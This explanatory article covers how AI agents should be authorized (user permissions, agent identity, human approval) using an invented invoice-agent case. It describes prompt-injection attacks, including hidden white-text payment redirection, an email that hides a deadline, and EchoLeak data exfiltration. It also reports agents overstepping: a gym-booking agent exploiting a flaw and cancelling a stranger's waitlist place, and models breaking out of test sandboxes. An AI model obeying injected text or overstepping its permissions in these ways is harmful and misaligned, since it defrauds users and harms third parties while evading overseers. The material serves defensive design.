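# Whose permissions an AI agent should use: the user's, its own limited set, or a person's approval for high-impact steps

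## The three ways to give an agent authority

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to act on other computer systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, manage calendars, write and release software, and handle bills. This work requires access to restricted systems such as mailboxes, code repositories and bank accounts, so whoever sets up an agent has to decide what it may access and on whose authority. The agent can use the permissions of the person it serves, have its own identity with a limited set of permissions, or stop before certain steps and wait for a person to approve them.

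### How an agent acts, and why it needs credentials

A language model alone only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, such as "search mail", "open file" and "make payment", each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, ordinary software around the model calls the service behind that tool and adds the reply to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, which may be another tool call. One instruction can lead to many such calls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget. That instruction could lead to hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and move funds.

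A tool call goes to a separate service that usually has no access to the conversation between the user and the agent. The service needs some other basis for accepting or refusing a request to move money or open a file, so each request carries a credential. This is most often an access token, a short digital pass that identifies the caller and lists its permissions as named scopes, such as "read invoices".

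None of this is unique to AI. South treats an agent as one more client application, like a phone app that fetches a person's email, and most of the mechanisms for authorizing phone apps also work for agents. But the link between what the user did and what the program does changes. A click on a "pay" button is fairly clear evidence that someone wanted to pay. If the user forwards a long email thread with the words "deal with this", the agent has to work out which actions that covers. If it decides to pay, the payment service receives the same sort of request as it would from a click.

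### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

When a request arrives, the system checks who is making it (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined both terms, along with "principal", the entity to which a system grants permissions. A principal can be a person, a program or an agent. The paper also called the principal the unit of accountability, because an investigator finds the principal's name in the log when something goes wrong.

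South divides agent authentication into two parts. The agent software has to prove its identity. The human user has to log in, and the system has to record that the user intends to give the agent particular permissions. Many quick set-ups skip both parts. A developer pastes an API key, a long-lived password for programs, into the agent's configuration file, and anyone who gets hold of the key can then call the service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, points out that such a key doesn't prove anyone's identity and typically gives access to everything the service offers.

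Authorization checks permission but doesn't check what the user wants, a limit that matters more for agents than for most software. If a token carries the scope "send mail", the mail service will send whatever message the request contains, whether the user wanted it sent, the agent misread the user, or a stranger's text steered the agent into sending it. Overreach is any action outside what the user asked for, whatever its cause. It can occur even when the system authenticates and authorizes every call correctly.

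### Impersonation and delegation

An agent acting for a person can present itself to a service in two ways, impersonation and delegation. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020), an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, gives the standard account of the difference. Under impersonation, the agent gets the user's rights within a defined context, and the service cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative. The token then names the user in one field and the agent in another, the "actor" field.

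Delegation makes an agent's actions easier to trace and stop than impersonation does. If an agent deletes a customer database at three in the morning while impersonating an employee, the log shows only the employee's name, though the employee may have been asleep. Under delegation, the log also names the agent, so an investigator knows to check it and an administrator can shut it off without locking out the employee.

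Impersonation and delegation differ in whose name the service receives, not in how much access the agent gets. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be limited in scope, time or number of uses. Under delegation, a user can still grant an agent every permission they have. An organisation that moves from impersonation to delegation gets a better record of what its agents do, but still has to decide how much they may do. The standard also allows for a case that is neither, in which a program acts on its own behalf with no user behind the request.

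### The three arrangements

An agent can use *the user's permissions*, which let it reach whatever that person can reach. Sometimes the agent impersonates the user, as when someone gives it a password or runs it under their own account on a laptop. NIST reports that handing personal and company credentials to agents has quickly become common. The user can also delegate authority to the agent through a token that names them both. With either method, nobody has to design a new set of permissions, and the agent cannot fetch a file for a user who could not open it themselves. The drawback is that the agent gets permissions for the person's whole job when it is usually doing one small part of it.

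*The agent's own limited set.* An administrator registers the agent as a principal in its own right, much as a company sets up an account for a new employee, and grants it a fixed list of permissions. The agent then has a service identity, and the list is its permission ceiling, the most it may do for any user. South expects that the most likely near-term pattern in companies is to take the kind of account that ordinary background programs already have and add details about the agent's model, provider and version. The administrator can work out the worst case from a single list, but that list is the same for every user and doesn't account for what the person asking is allowed to do.

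*A person's approval.* Before a high-impact step, the agent halts and the system sends a person an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or deny that one action. A step is high-impact if it is hard to undo, or if it moves money, data or permissions in a way that could do serious harm. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early form of this idea too. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that somebody must follow before getting access, which gives human judgment a chance to intervene. They also recommended, where feasible, locks that need two keys in separate hands, so that no single accident or deception can open them. An approval prompt works like a second key only if the person looks at the request, and NIST warns that frequent prompts train people to click "allow" without thinking.

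An agent can use the user's permissions or its own limited set, and either arrangement can also require a person's approval for high-impact steps. People often list these as three alternatives, which muddles the choice, because approval determines who decides on a step, not whose permissions it uses. When a manager approves a payment, the payment still has to run under either the manager's permissions or the agent's. Approval therefore can't replace either arrangement. Describing a safeguard as "a human in the loop" also leaves out what the agent can do on the steps that no one reviews.

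### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew why these choices are hard long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something the machine can run. When they ran it, they could name a file for it to write debugging notes to.

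Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write these to a file in the system directory where the compiler was stored. They gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the destination for debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

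The customer had no authority over the billing file but used the compiler's authority by supplying the file's name. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and the system, with no way to keep them apart. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its permissions gets it to use them on their behalf.

Hardy found problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse to write only to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy instead wanted a "capability", an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and grants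 access to it. A customer who wants debugging notes gives the compiler a ticket for the destination file. A customer without a ticket for the billing file therefore can't direct the compiler to write there.

Hardy's term now appears in official advice on AI agents. In May 2026 the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies describe someone with few permissions manipulating a trusted agent into doing things that person could not do directly. The log may look normal because the action ran under the agent's trusted identity.

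### When the deputy reads instructions

In an agent, text plays the part of the customer's file name. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to get text to the agent, such as an email, a web page or a shared document.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate for interview. He argues that this differs from Hardy's problem, where engineers could repair the compiler because a conventional program can keep data and commands in separate channels. A language model receives the user's request and the applicant's CV as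 one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next, so there is no hard boundary for a repair to enforce. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate the vulnerability.

That also casts some doubt on Hardy's remedy when it is used on its own. Tickets protected the billing file because fixed code determined which ticket went with which output, and nothing a customer typed could change that. In an agent, the model's output selects the tool, and any text the model reads can influence the selection. An agent that properly holds one ticket for reading mail and another for making payments can still present the payment ticket because of something in the mail. David C therefore recommends assessing the damage from an injection as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. By that standard, an agent's permissions matter at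 least as much as how well it resists injection.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. NIST describes agents that work from broad instructions, try several routes to a goal, and use tools or data nobody expected, which can result in deleting a whole dataset. Restricting an agent's permissions limits this damage as well as what an attacker can do.

### Least privilege

Most security engineers apply a rule here from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

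To apply least privilege, someone has to know in advance what the job needs. That was easy for Hardy's compiler, which needed only one statistics file and whatever file the customer had the right to name. An agent told to sort out a supplier's complaint might need the mailbox, the order history, the refund system, or none of them. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do. An agent with too few permissions fails at ordinary work or keeps interrupting people for more, while one with enough for every eventuality carries permissions on every task that only a few tasks require.

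### The invoice agent

This section uses one invented case to compare the arrangements. The Five Eyes guidance uses a similar example, a procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, according to Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning*.

A company has an agent that reads mail from suppliers and can pay their bills. Two employees use it, a clerk and a manager. The clerk may read invoices but not pay them. The manager may read invoices, pay up to $50,000, and read staff pay records, which come with the manager's job but have nothing to do with suppliers. The company has also set limits for the agent in case it gives the agent its own identity. Under those limits, the agent could read invoices and pay up to $2,000 on each.

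| | Read invoices | Pay bills | Read staff pay records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | Yes | Up to $50,000 | Yes |
| Agent's own ceiling | Yes | Up to $2,000 each | No |

The suppliers have no permissions in the company's systems at all. They can send mail, and the agent reads it.

An invoice arrives from a longtime supplier. It looks ordinary, but it contains an instruction below the total, in white text on a white background, for any software processing the document to send the payment to a different bank account. The clerk and the manager both have the agent go through the morning's mail, so it may be working for either of them when it opens the invoice.

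## Listing what the agent can do and who can steer it

The company can't judge whose permissions the invoice agent should use until it knows what the agent could do with them and who could influence the agent. To find out, it needs an action list of everything the agent can do and a source list of everything the agent reads.

### The action list

Each action gets its own row, which records how much damage it could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it affects people outside the company. Outside effects are recorded separately because a company can restore its own files from a backup but can't take back a message it has sent to a stranger. Public competitions in attacking agents provide a checklist of possible damage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, describes one in which contestants try to make agents leak private data, destroy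 data, compromise systems or make unintended payments.

One tool may need several rows. If the invoice agent's payment tool sends money to whatever account number the request contains, paying a supplier's usual account and paying a new one carry very different risks. Suppose also that the mail tool, like many, can both read mail and send replies.

| Action | Possible damage | Can anyone undo it? | Reaches outsiders? |
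|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail and invoices | Low if the text stays inside the company | Nothing to undo | No |
| Read staff pay records | Exposes private data if the agent passes it on | Not once the data has left | Only through another action |
| Reply to a supplier | Leaks data, or makes a false promise | No | Yes |
| Pay a supplier's usual account | Wrong amount, or the same bill twice | Usually, if the supplier cooperates | Yes |
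| Pay a new account | Loss of the whole payment | Often not | Yes |

The row for staff pay records applies only if the agent uses the manager's permissions, and how large a payment the agent could make also depends on the permission arrangement. It makes sense to fill in the list for the broadest arrangement being considered, then see what each narrower one removes.

The list also goes out of date. In the Five Eyes guidance, NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies describe an organisation that reviewed its procurement agent's permissions only when it deployed the agent. An attacker later compromised a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gained all those permissions. Whoever connects a new tool should add its rows to both lists.

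### The source list

The source list has a row for each kind of text that enters the model's input and a column for who can write to it. That column should name everyone who *could* write to it, often a much larger group than those who normally do.

| Text the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company's IT staff |
| The request | The clerk or the manager |
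| Mail and attached invoices | Anyone who has the address |
| Replies from the payment service | The service, plus suppliers, whose names and invoice references appear in them |
| Descriptions of the tools | The firms that make the tools |
| The agent's notes from earlier tasks | Anyone who wrote the text behind the notes |

The company shouldn't mark supplier mail as trusted, even though the invoice with the white text came from a longtime supplier. A thief may have broken into the supplier's mailbox or forged its address, so the row has to read "anyone".

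People tend to forget the last three rows. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that a connected tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Outsiders can also write in places that look like part of a trusted system. In the large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attackers' text appeared in code comments, configuration files, customer reviews, and the sidebars and advertisements of web pages.

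### Three routes to overreach

Outsiders can steer the agent through prompt injection, by putting instructions in any source on the list that they can write to. The white text in the invoice is an attempt at this.

A user can also get a more privileged agent to do something the user isn't allowed to do. If the invoice agent has its own identity and the clerk tells it to settle the morning's bills, it might pay them even though the clerk has no right to pay anything. This is another case of the confused deputy, and it can happen without the clerk hiding anything or even knowing the rule. In a more hostile example from NCSC-NZ and its partners, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company devices. An insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that, regardless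 of who asks.

The agent can also overstep without anyone steering it, while trying to finish its task. If the invoice agent is told to clear all overdue bills, it might find that one exceeds its $2,000 limit and pay it in two halves.

The three routes need different defences. Screening incoming mail may stop some injections, but it won't stop the clerk, whose request arrives through a legitimate channel. Checking who is asking would stop the clerk, but not an injection that arrives while the manager is using the agent. Neither defence helps when the agent oversteps on its own. In all three cases the harm comes from an action on the list, so removing or limiting that action reduces the harm whatever the cause.

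### From a document to a tool call

Database programmers faced a similar problem with attackers who typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by having the program send the database a fixed command with blanks, then send the user's text separately to fill them. The database never treats that text as a command.

A language model has no such blanks, since it receives everything as one stream of text. Software adds markers showing where each part came from, and developers train models to follow the company and the user over text that comes back from a tool. This training works most of the time, but the software doesn't enforce that priority.

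The agent's job makes the separation even harder. The company wants the invoice to influence the payment, since it contains the amount, the due date and the account number. Real suppliers and fraudsters both write "our bank details have changed". To tell them apart, the model has to judge whether the sentence is true, and the sentence alone may not contain enough information for that.

Dziemian and colleagues give an example of how an attacker can steer an agent through email. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The mail tool returns several messages, including a fake marketing email with an instruction to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. That instruction enters the model's input along with the other messages. The model then calls the mail tool to mark the deadline message as read, and the mail service does so because the agent has permission.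 The user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

An attack on the invoice agent would follow the same path. A person can't see white text on a white background, but software that extracts the file's text includes it with the rest. The model then produces a payment request with the thief's account number. People expect payments from this agent, so its choice of tool doesn't look odd. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately built their scenarios around harmful actions close to the agent's real task.

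They also required most attacks to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, because users tend to read only that. This affects the "can anyone undo it?" column, because a bank may be able to stop a transfer reported within the hour, but a company that relies on the agent's summary may not find out until the real supplier complains weeks later.

### How often injection succeeds

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of AI models on safety tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, was 94.3%, so a company's choice of model can change an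 attacker's success rate about fortyfold. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Developers also publish results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, covers Anthropic's July figures from a Gray Swan test. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that in a separate test of agents that operate a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only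 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as mail and web pages. The lower figure is the relevant one for the invoice agent because it reads outside content all day.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan injection test, December 2026 | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Same | 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
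| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Same | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test, October 2026 | Not given | About 2.9% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan injection test, July 2026 | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 1 | 3.1% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
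| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |

The July and December rows don't show a trend, because their figures may come from different attacks. The changelog of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark.

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show why the number of attempts matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3.1% and 15 attempts, that is about 38%. The measured rate was 20%, because the attempts are not independent. An attack that always works in three scenarios out of a hundred and never in the rest would have a 3% success rate after one attempt or fifteen. Real models fall between these two cases, so the formula tends to overstate the risk, but the rate for a single attempt can badly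 understate it.

Results for older models show how much the success rate can rise with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a rate for that 2025 model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the same model operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards, one attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th. Newer models have replaced both, but a company should still look for a figure from a setting like its own, because a good score in a coding test doesn't establish that an agent is safe with invoices.

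The most detailed public account of how people find these attacks still comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran on 13 models from late 2025. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked. Some attack strategies also worked across several families of models, so an attacker may be able to practise on one model in private and then send the finished text to a company that uses another.

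In some respects the contestants had it easier than a thief would, because they saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Someone writing to the invoice agent would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attackers who adapt over several exchanges, as a fake supplier could do by email. They also note that adaptive attackers have broken defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero, which is a reason to be careful with the 0% in the browser test. *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of long office tasks, found attacks that worked on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in finding them.

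Each attempt takes an attacker almost no effort. If someone sends 15 doctored invoices to each of 1,000 companies and succeeds against 2% of the companies, 20 companies lose money.

### When nobody steers the agent

Injection rates don't include cases where an agent oversteps without being attacked. In a notice on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The directorate called this specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets a goal but conflicts with what the user intended.

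The agency based its notice on an ABC News report from the day before. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* describes how a man named Andrew was trying out OpenClaw, a popular agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. He asked for a place in a morning class, and the agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it book far in advance. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list and described this as a test. Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* adds that this moved Andrew up only one place, to third. He asked the agent to undo it, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes its reply: "bad news — I can't add them back".

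The case differs a little from the agency's summary, because Andrew had asked a question, not given an order, and the agent didn't get him what he had asked about. The evidence is also thin, consisting mainly of Andrew's account and his agent's messages. The maker of the booking software told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Engadget remarks that some such stories feel like marketing stunts. The retellings differ on whether the agent could book weeks or months ahead.

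The account is still plausible, because testers have seen similar behaviour under controlled conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

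Newer models do this less. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and most could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. These scenarios invite overreach far more than everyday work such as processing invoices, so the rates don't carry over to such work. Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

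A company's action list has to cover whatever the connected services will accept, including requests that no button on the screen would send. In the gym case, a list based on the gym's rules would have included "book a class" and "cancel my own booking". But according to the agent, the booking system accepted cancellations of anyone's booking because it never checked whose it was. The invoice agent's payment limits belong on the list only if the payment service enforces them. If they appear only in the agent's instructions, the company should assume that the agent can exceed them.

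### How much harm the permissions must contain

Once both lists are complete, the company can check which actions text from each source could trigger. Injection still sometimes gets past the best models, so the company should follow David C's advice and assume that an attacker can use the agent's tools directly. Because anyone can send mail to the invoice agent, the company should plan as though anyone could attempt any action on the agent's list.

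With the manager's permissions, a stranger could then use an email to make the agent send $50,000 to a new account or reply with staff pay records. With its own limited permissions, the agent can't read the pay records or pay more than $2,000 at a time, although a thief could send more than one invoice. With the clerk's permissions, the agent can't pay anyone, but it can still leak what is in the invoices. Switching from Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to Gemini 4 Argon would make all of these losses much rarer but wouldn't reduce their size. For example, the manager's permissions would still allow a fraudulent payment of up to $50,000.

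## Letting the agent act with the user's permissions

The company could let the invoice agent work with the permissions of the employee using it. The usual ways to do this, from weakest to strongest, are a shared password, a program running under the user's own computer account, an OAuth grant and a token exchange. They differ in how much of the employee's access the agent gets and in whether the payment service can tell the agent from the employee.

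### A shared password or a logged-in browser

The manager could type their password into the agent's settings or let the agent operate a browser that is already logged in. Either way, the agent impersonates the manager. It can do everything the manager can do on that site for as long as the password or session remains valid, and the site can't distinguish its actions from the manager's.

Agents still commonly act with their users' permissions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right. The rest run them on shared API keys or people's credentials.

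South considers browser agents especially hard to control because they use the buttons and forms meant for people, bypassing the checks that services apply to programs. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, such agents would sign their web requests. The signature would let a site recognise a visitor as an agent from a known provider, but it wouldn't show what the user had allowed the agent to do.

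A site that can't recognise an agent may also cause harm without an attack. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that logs in to a telemedicine site as a physician. The site opens all the patient records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a routine caveat, which the physician overlooks. With information about the agent's limits, the site could have prompted a person to review the video.

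A password in the model's input can also leak, because a prompt injection may get the model to repeat it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, therefore say that the model must never have access to credentials and that the software around it should hold them instead. Their draft has some official standing because a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has adopted it. The rule stops an attacker from stealing the password, but the attacker could still trick the agent into using it.

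### An agent under the user's own computer account

Many people run agents on their own laptops, especially to write software. An operating system normally gives a program the permissions of the account that started it, so the agent can open, change or delete any file the user can. It gets this access without anyone granting it, and there is no token whose scopes someone could narrow.

An agent on a laptop can reach other services too, because people and programs often save keys to those services in ordinary files. NIST warns that an agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. It suggests running local agents in a sandbox that limits which files and commands they can use, so they have fewer permissions than the user.

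### An OAuth grant with scopes

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. It lets a person give a program some of their access without giving it their password. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to the company's authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens, with a list of the scopes it wants.
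2. The manager logs in there, reads the list and agrees.
3. The server issues an access token that carries those scopes and expires after a set time.
4. The agent's software attaches the token to each request, and the payment service checks it before acting.

Scopes let the manager give the agent only some permissions. A token for reading invoices and making payments won't give access to the staff pay records. But scopes are often broad, and "make payments" may cover any payment to anyone. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth that allows narrower grants, such as a single payment to a particular account.

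Many access tokens also work for anyone who gets hold of them. NIST recommends tying each token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so a stolen copy is useless without the key.

### Token exchange

With token exchange, the agent's software trades the user's token for a new one meant for a particular service. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, the software can send the authorization server the manager's token, to show whose authority the agent would use, along with the agent's own token, to show which program is asking. The request can also specify the target service and the scopes. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy and can look in the manager's token for a "may_act" field, which identifies a program allowed to act for the manager.

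If everything is in order, the server issues a token. Decoded, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1796634300,
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.create",
  "sub": "manager@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent@company.example"
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" field, short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the request relies on, in this case the manager. The payment service looks up the manager's limit and allows payments of up to $50,000. If the field contained the clerk's name, the service would reject any payment. The "act" field, short for actor, identifies the invoice agent as the one making the request.

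The other fields identify the server that issued the token, the service it is for, its scopes and its expiry time. None of them records what the manager asked for. If the white text in the invoice hijacks the agent, its request to pay the thief carries the same token as a request to pay a real supplier.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee delegation. If the agent's software sends only the manager's token, the server has no actor to record and can issue only an impersonation token. The receiving service also has to read and use the "act" field. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across token types.

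### What OAuth takes for granted

Otsuka and colleagues identify two assumptions in OAuth that agents break: that a person is present to consent, and that the program connects directly to a single service.

Someone who connects a calendar app has a fair idea of what it will do. But the manager agrees to "make payments" before the agent has opened the mail, when nobody knows which payments it will try to make. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to work out which permissions a task needs before the agent asks for them, but their draft doesn't cover how that step would work.

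The agent may also still be working after the manager has gone home and the token has expired. Jones and colleagues let the server issue a refresh token, which the software can trade for new access tokens when no user is present. The agent can then keep running on consent that may be days old. Under another standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the server sends a request to the person's phone, and the agent can continue once they approve. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of actions agents take, and people who receive too many prompts tend to stop reading them.

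The single hop is a problem because agents often reach services through other programs. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agent logs in to an MCP server, which then calls the payment service. South notes that MCP doesn't yet fully standardise how the server should identify itself on that second call, so developers often build their own solutions. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it without a separate check for each. The server becomes a confused deputy if it calls the payment service with its own powerful key, because the clerk's lack of permission no longer blocks the request.

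Agents can also pass work to other agents. Token exchange can record the chain by placing one "act" field inside another, but Jones and colleagues say services must base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. The payment service therefore can't use an untrustworthy agent earlier in the chain as grounds for refusing a request. Each agent should pass on no more permissions than it received, but Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format that would let the last service verify this.

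South concludes that OAuth works well when the user is present and every service belongs to the same organisation. The invoice agent meets both conditions while someone goes through the morning's mail with it. Managing the agent would be harder if the clerk and the manager both gave it instructions in one group chat, because South found no popular protocol for agents that several people share. The software would have to choose a token for each request, and a wrong choice could give the clerk the manager's authority.

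### Why use the person's permissions

The main advantage is that users can't use the agent to gain access they don't already have. If the clerk tells it to settle the morning's bills, the payment service checks the clerk's permissions and rejects the payment. The agent doesn't have to recognise that the request is improper. The insider in the Five Eyes example, who got a patching agent to delete firewall logs, would have failed for the same reason.

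This also applies to reading. South advises companies to keep an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. An agent that can read more than its user may reveal the extra material in an answer, even if nobody intended it to.

The company can also keep its existing rules. It may have thousands of decisions on record about who can open which folder or approve which expense, and recreating them for an agent would take a long time. But only the rules that software enforces carry over. If the manager always phones a supplier before paying a new account, that habit isn't in any permission system, and the agent may not follow it.

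When an employee leaves, closing their account should end the agent's access too, but this can take time. Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange is a one-time event, so cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the new one. Short lifetimes help, and a token in one of their examples lasts 60 seconds. Because an agent can do a lot in a minute, South also suggests limiting how many operations a token allows.

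### What a hijacked agent inherits

The main disadvantage is that people have far more access than any one task requires. They keep old permissions when they change jobs, or receive a standard set for their role. Most of that access goes unused when a person has to decide to use it and do so by hand. An agent can use it within seconds, and an email from a stranger may be enough to make it do so.

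If the white text hijacks the invoice agent while the manager is using it, the damage depends partly on how the agent got the manager's permissions.

| Form | What the hijacked agent can reach | Who appears in the payment log |
|---|---|---|
| Password or logged-in browser | Payments up to $50,000, staff pay records and anything else open to that login | Manager |
| Manager's computer account, with saved logins | The same, plus the files on the computer | Manager |
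| OAuth grant for invoices and payments | Payments up to $50,000, but no pay records | Manager, and perhaps an ID for the agent's software |
| Token exchange with the same scopes | The same as the OAuth grant | Manager and agent, if the service logs both |

Better tokens can protect the pay records, which the agent doesn't need, but they can't remove the payment risk in the same way, since paying bills is the agent's job and the manager's limit is $50,000. In the clerk's session, a hijacked agent can't pay anyone under any of these forms, as long as the payment service checks the clerk's permissions, but it can't pay the company's real bills either. The manager's access is much larger than the job requires, so the thief's chances depend on whether the clerk or the manager opens the mail.

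Researchers at Aim Labs found an attack that worked in much the same way on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot can read the emails and files that its user can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could use one email to steal data from it. Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025.

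The email contained instructions written to look like an ordinary business request. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image without a click, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

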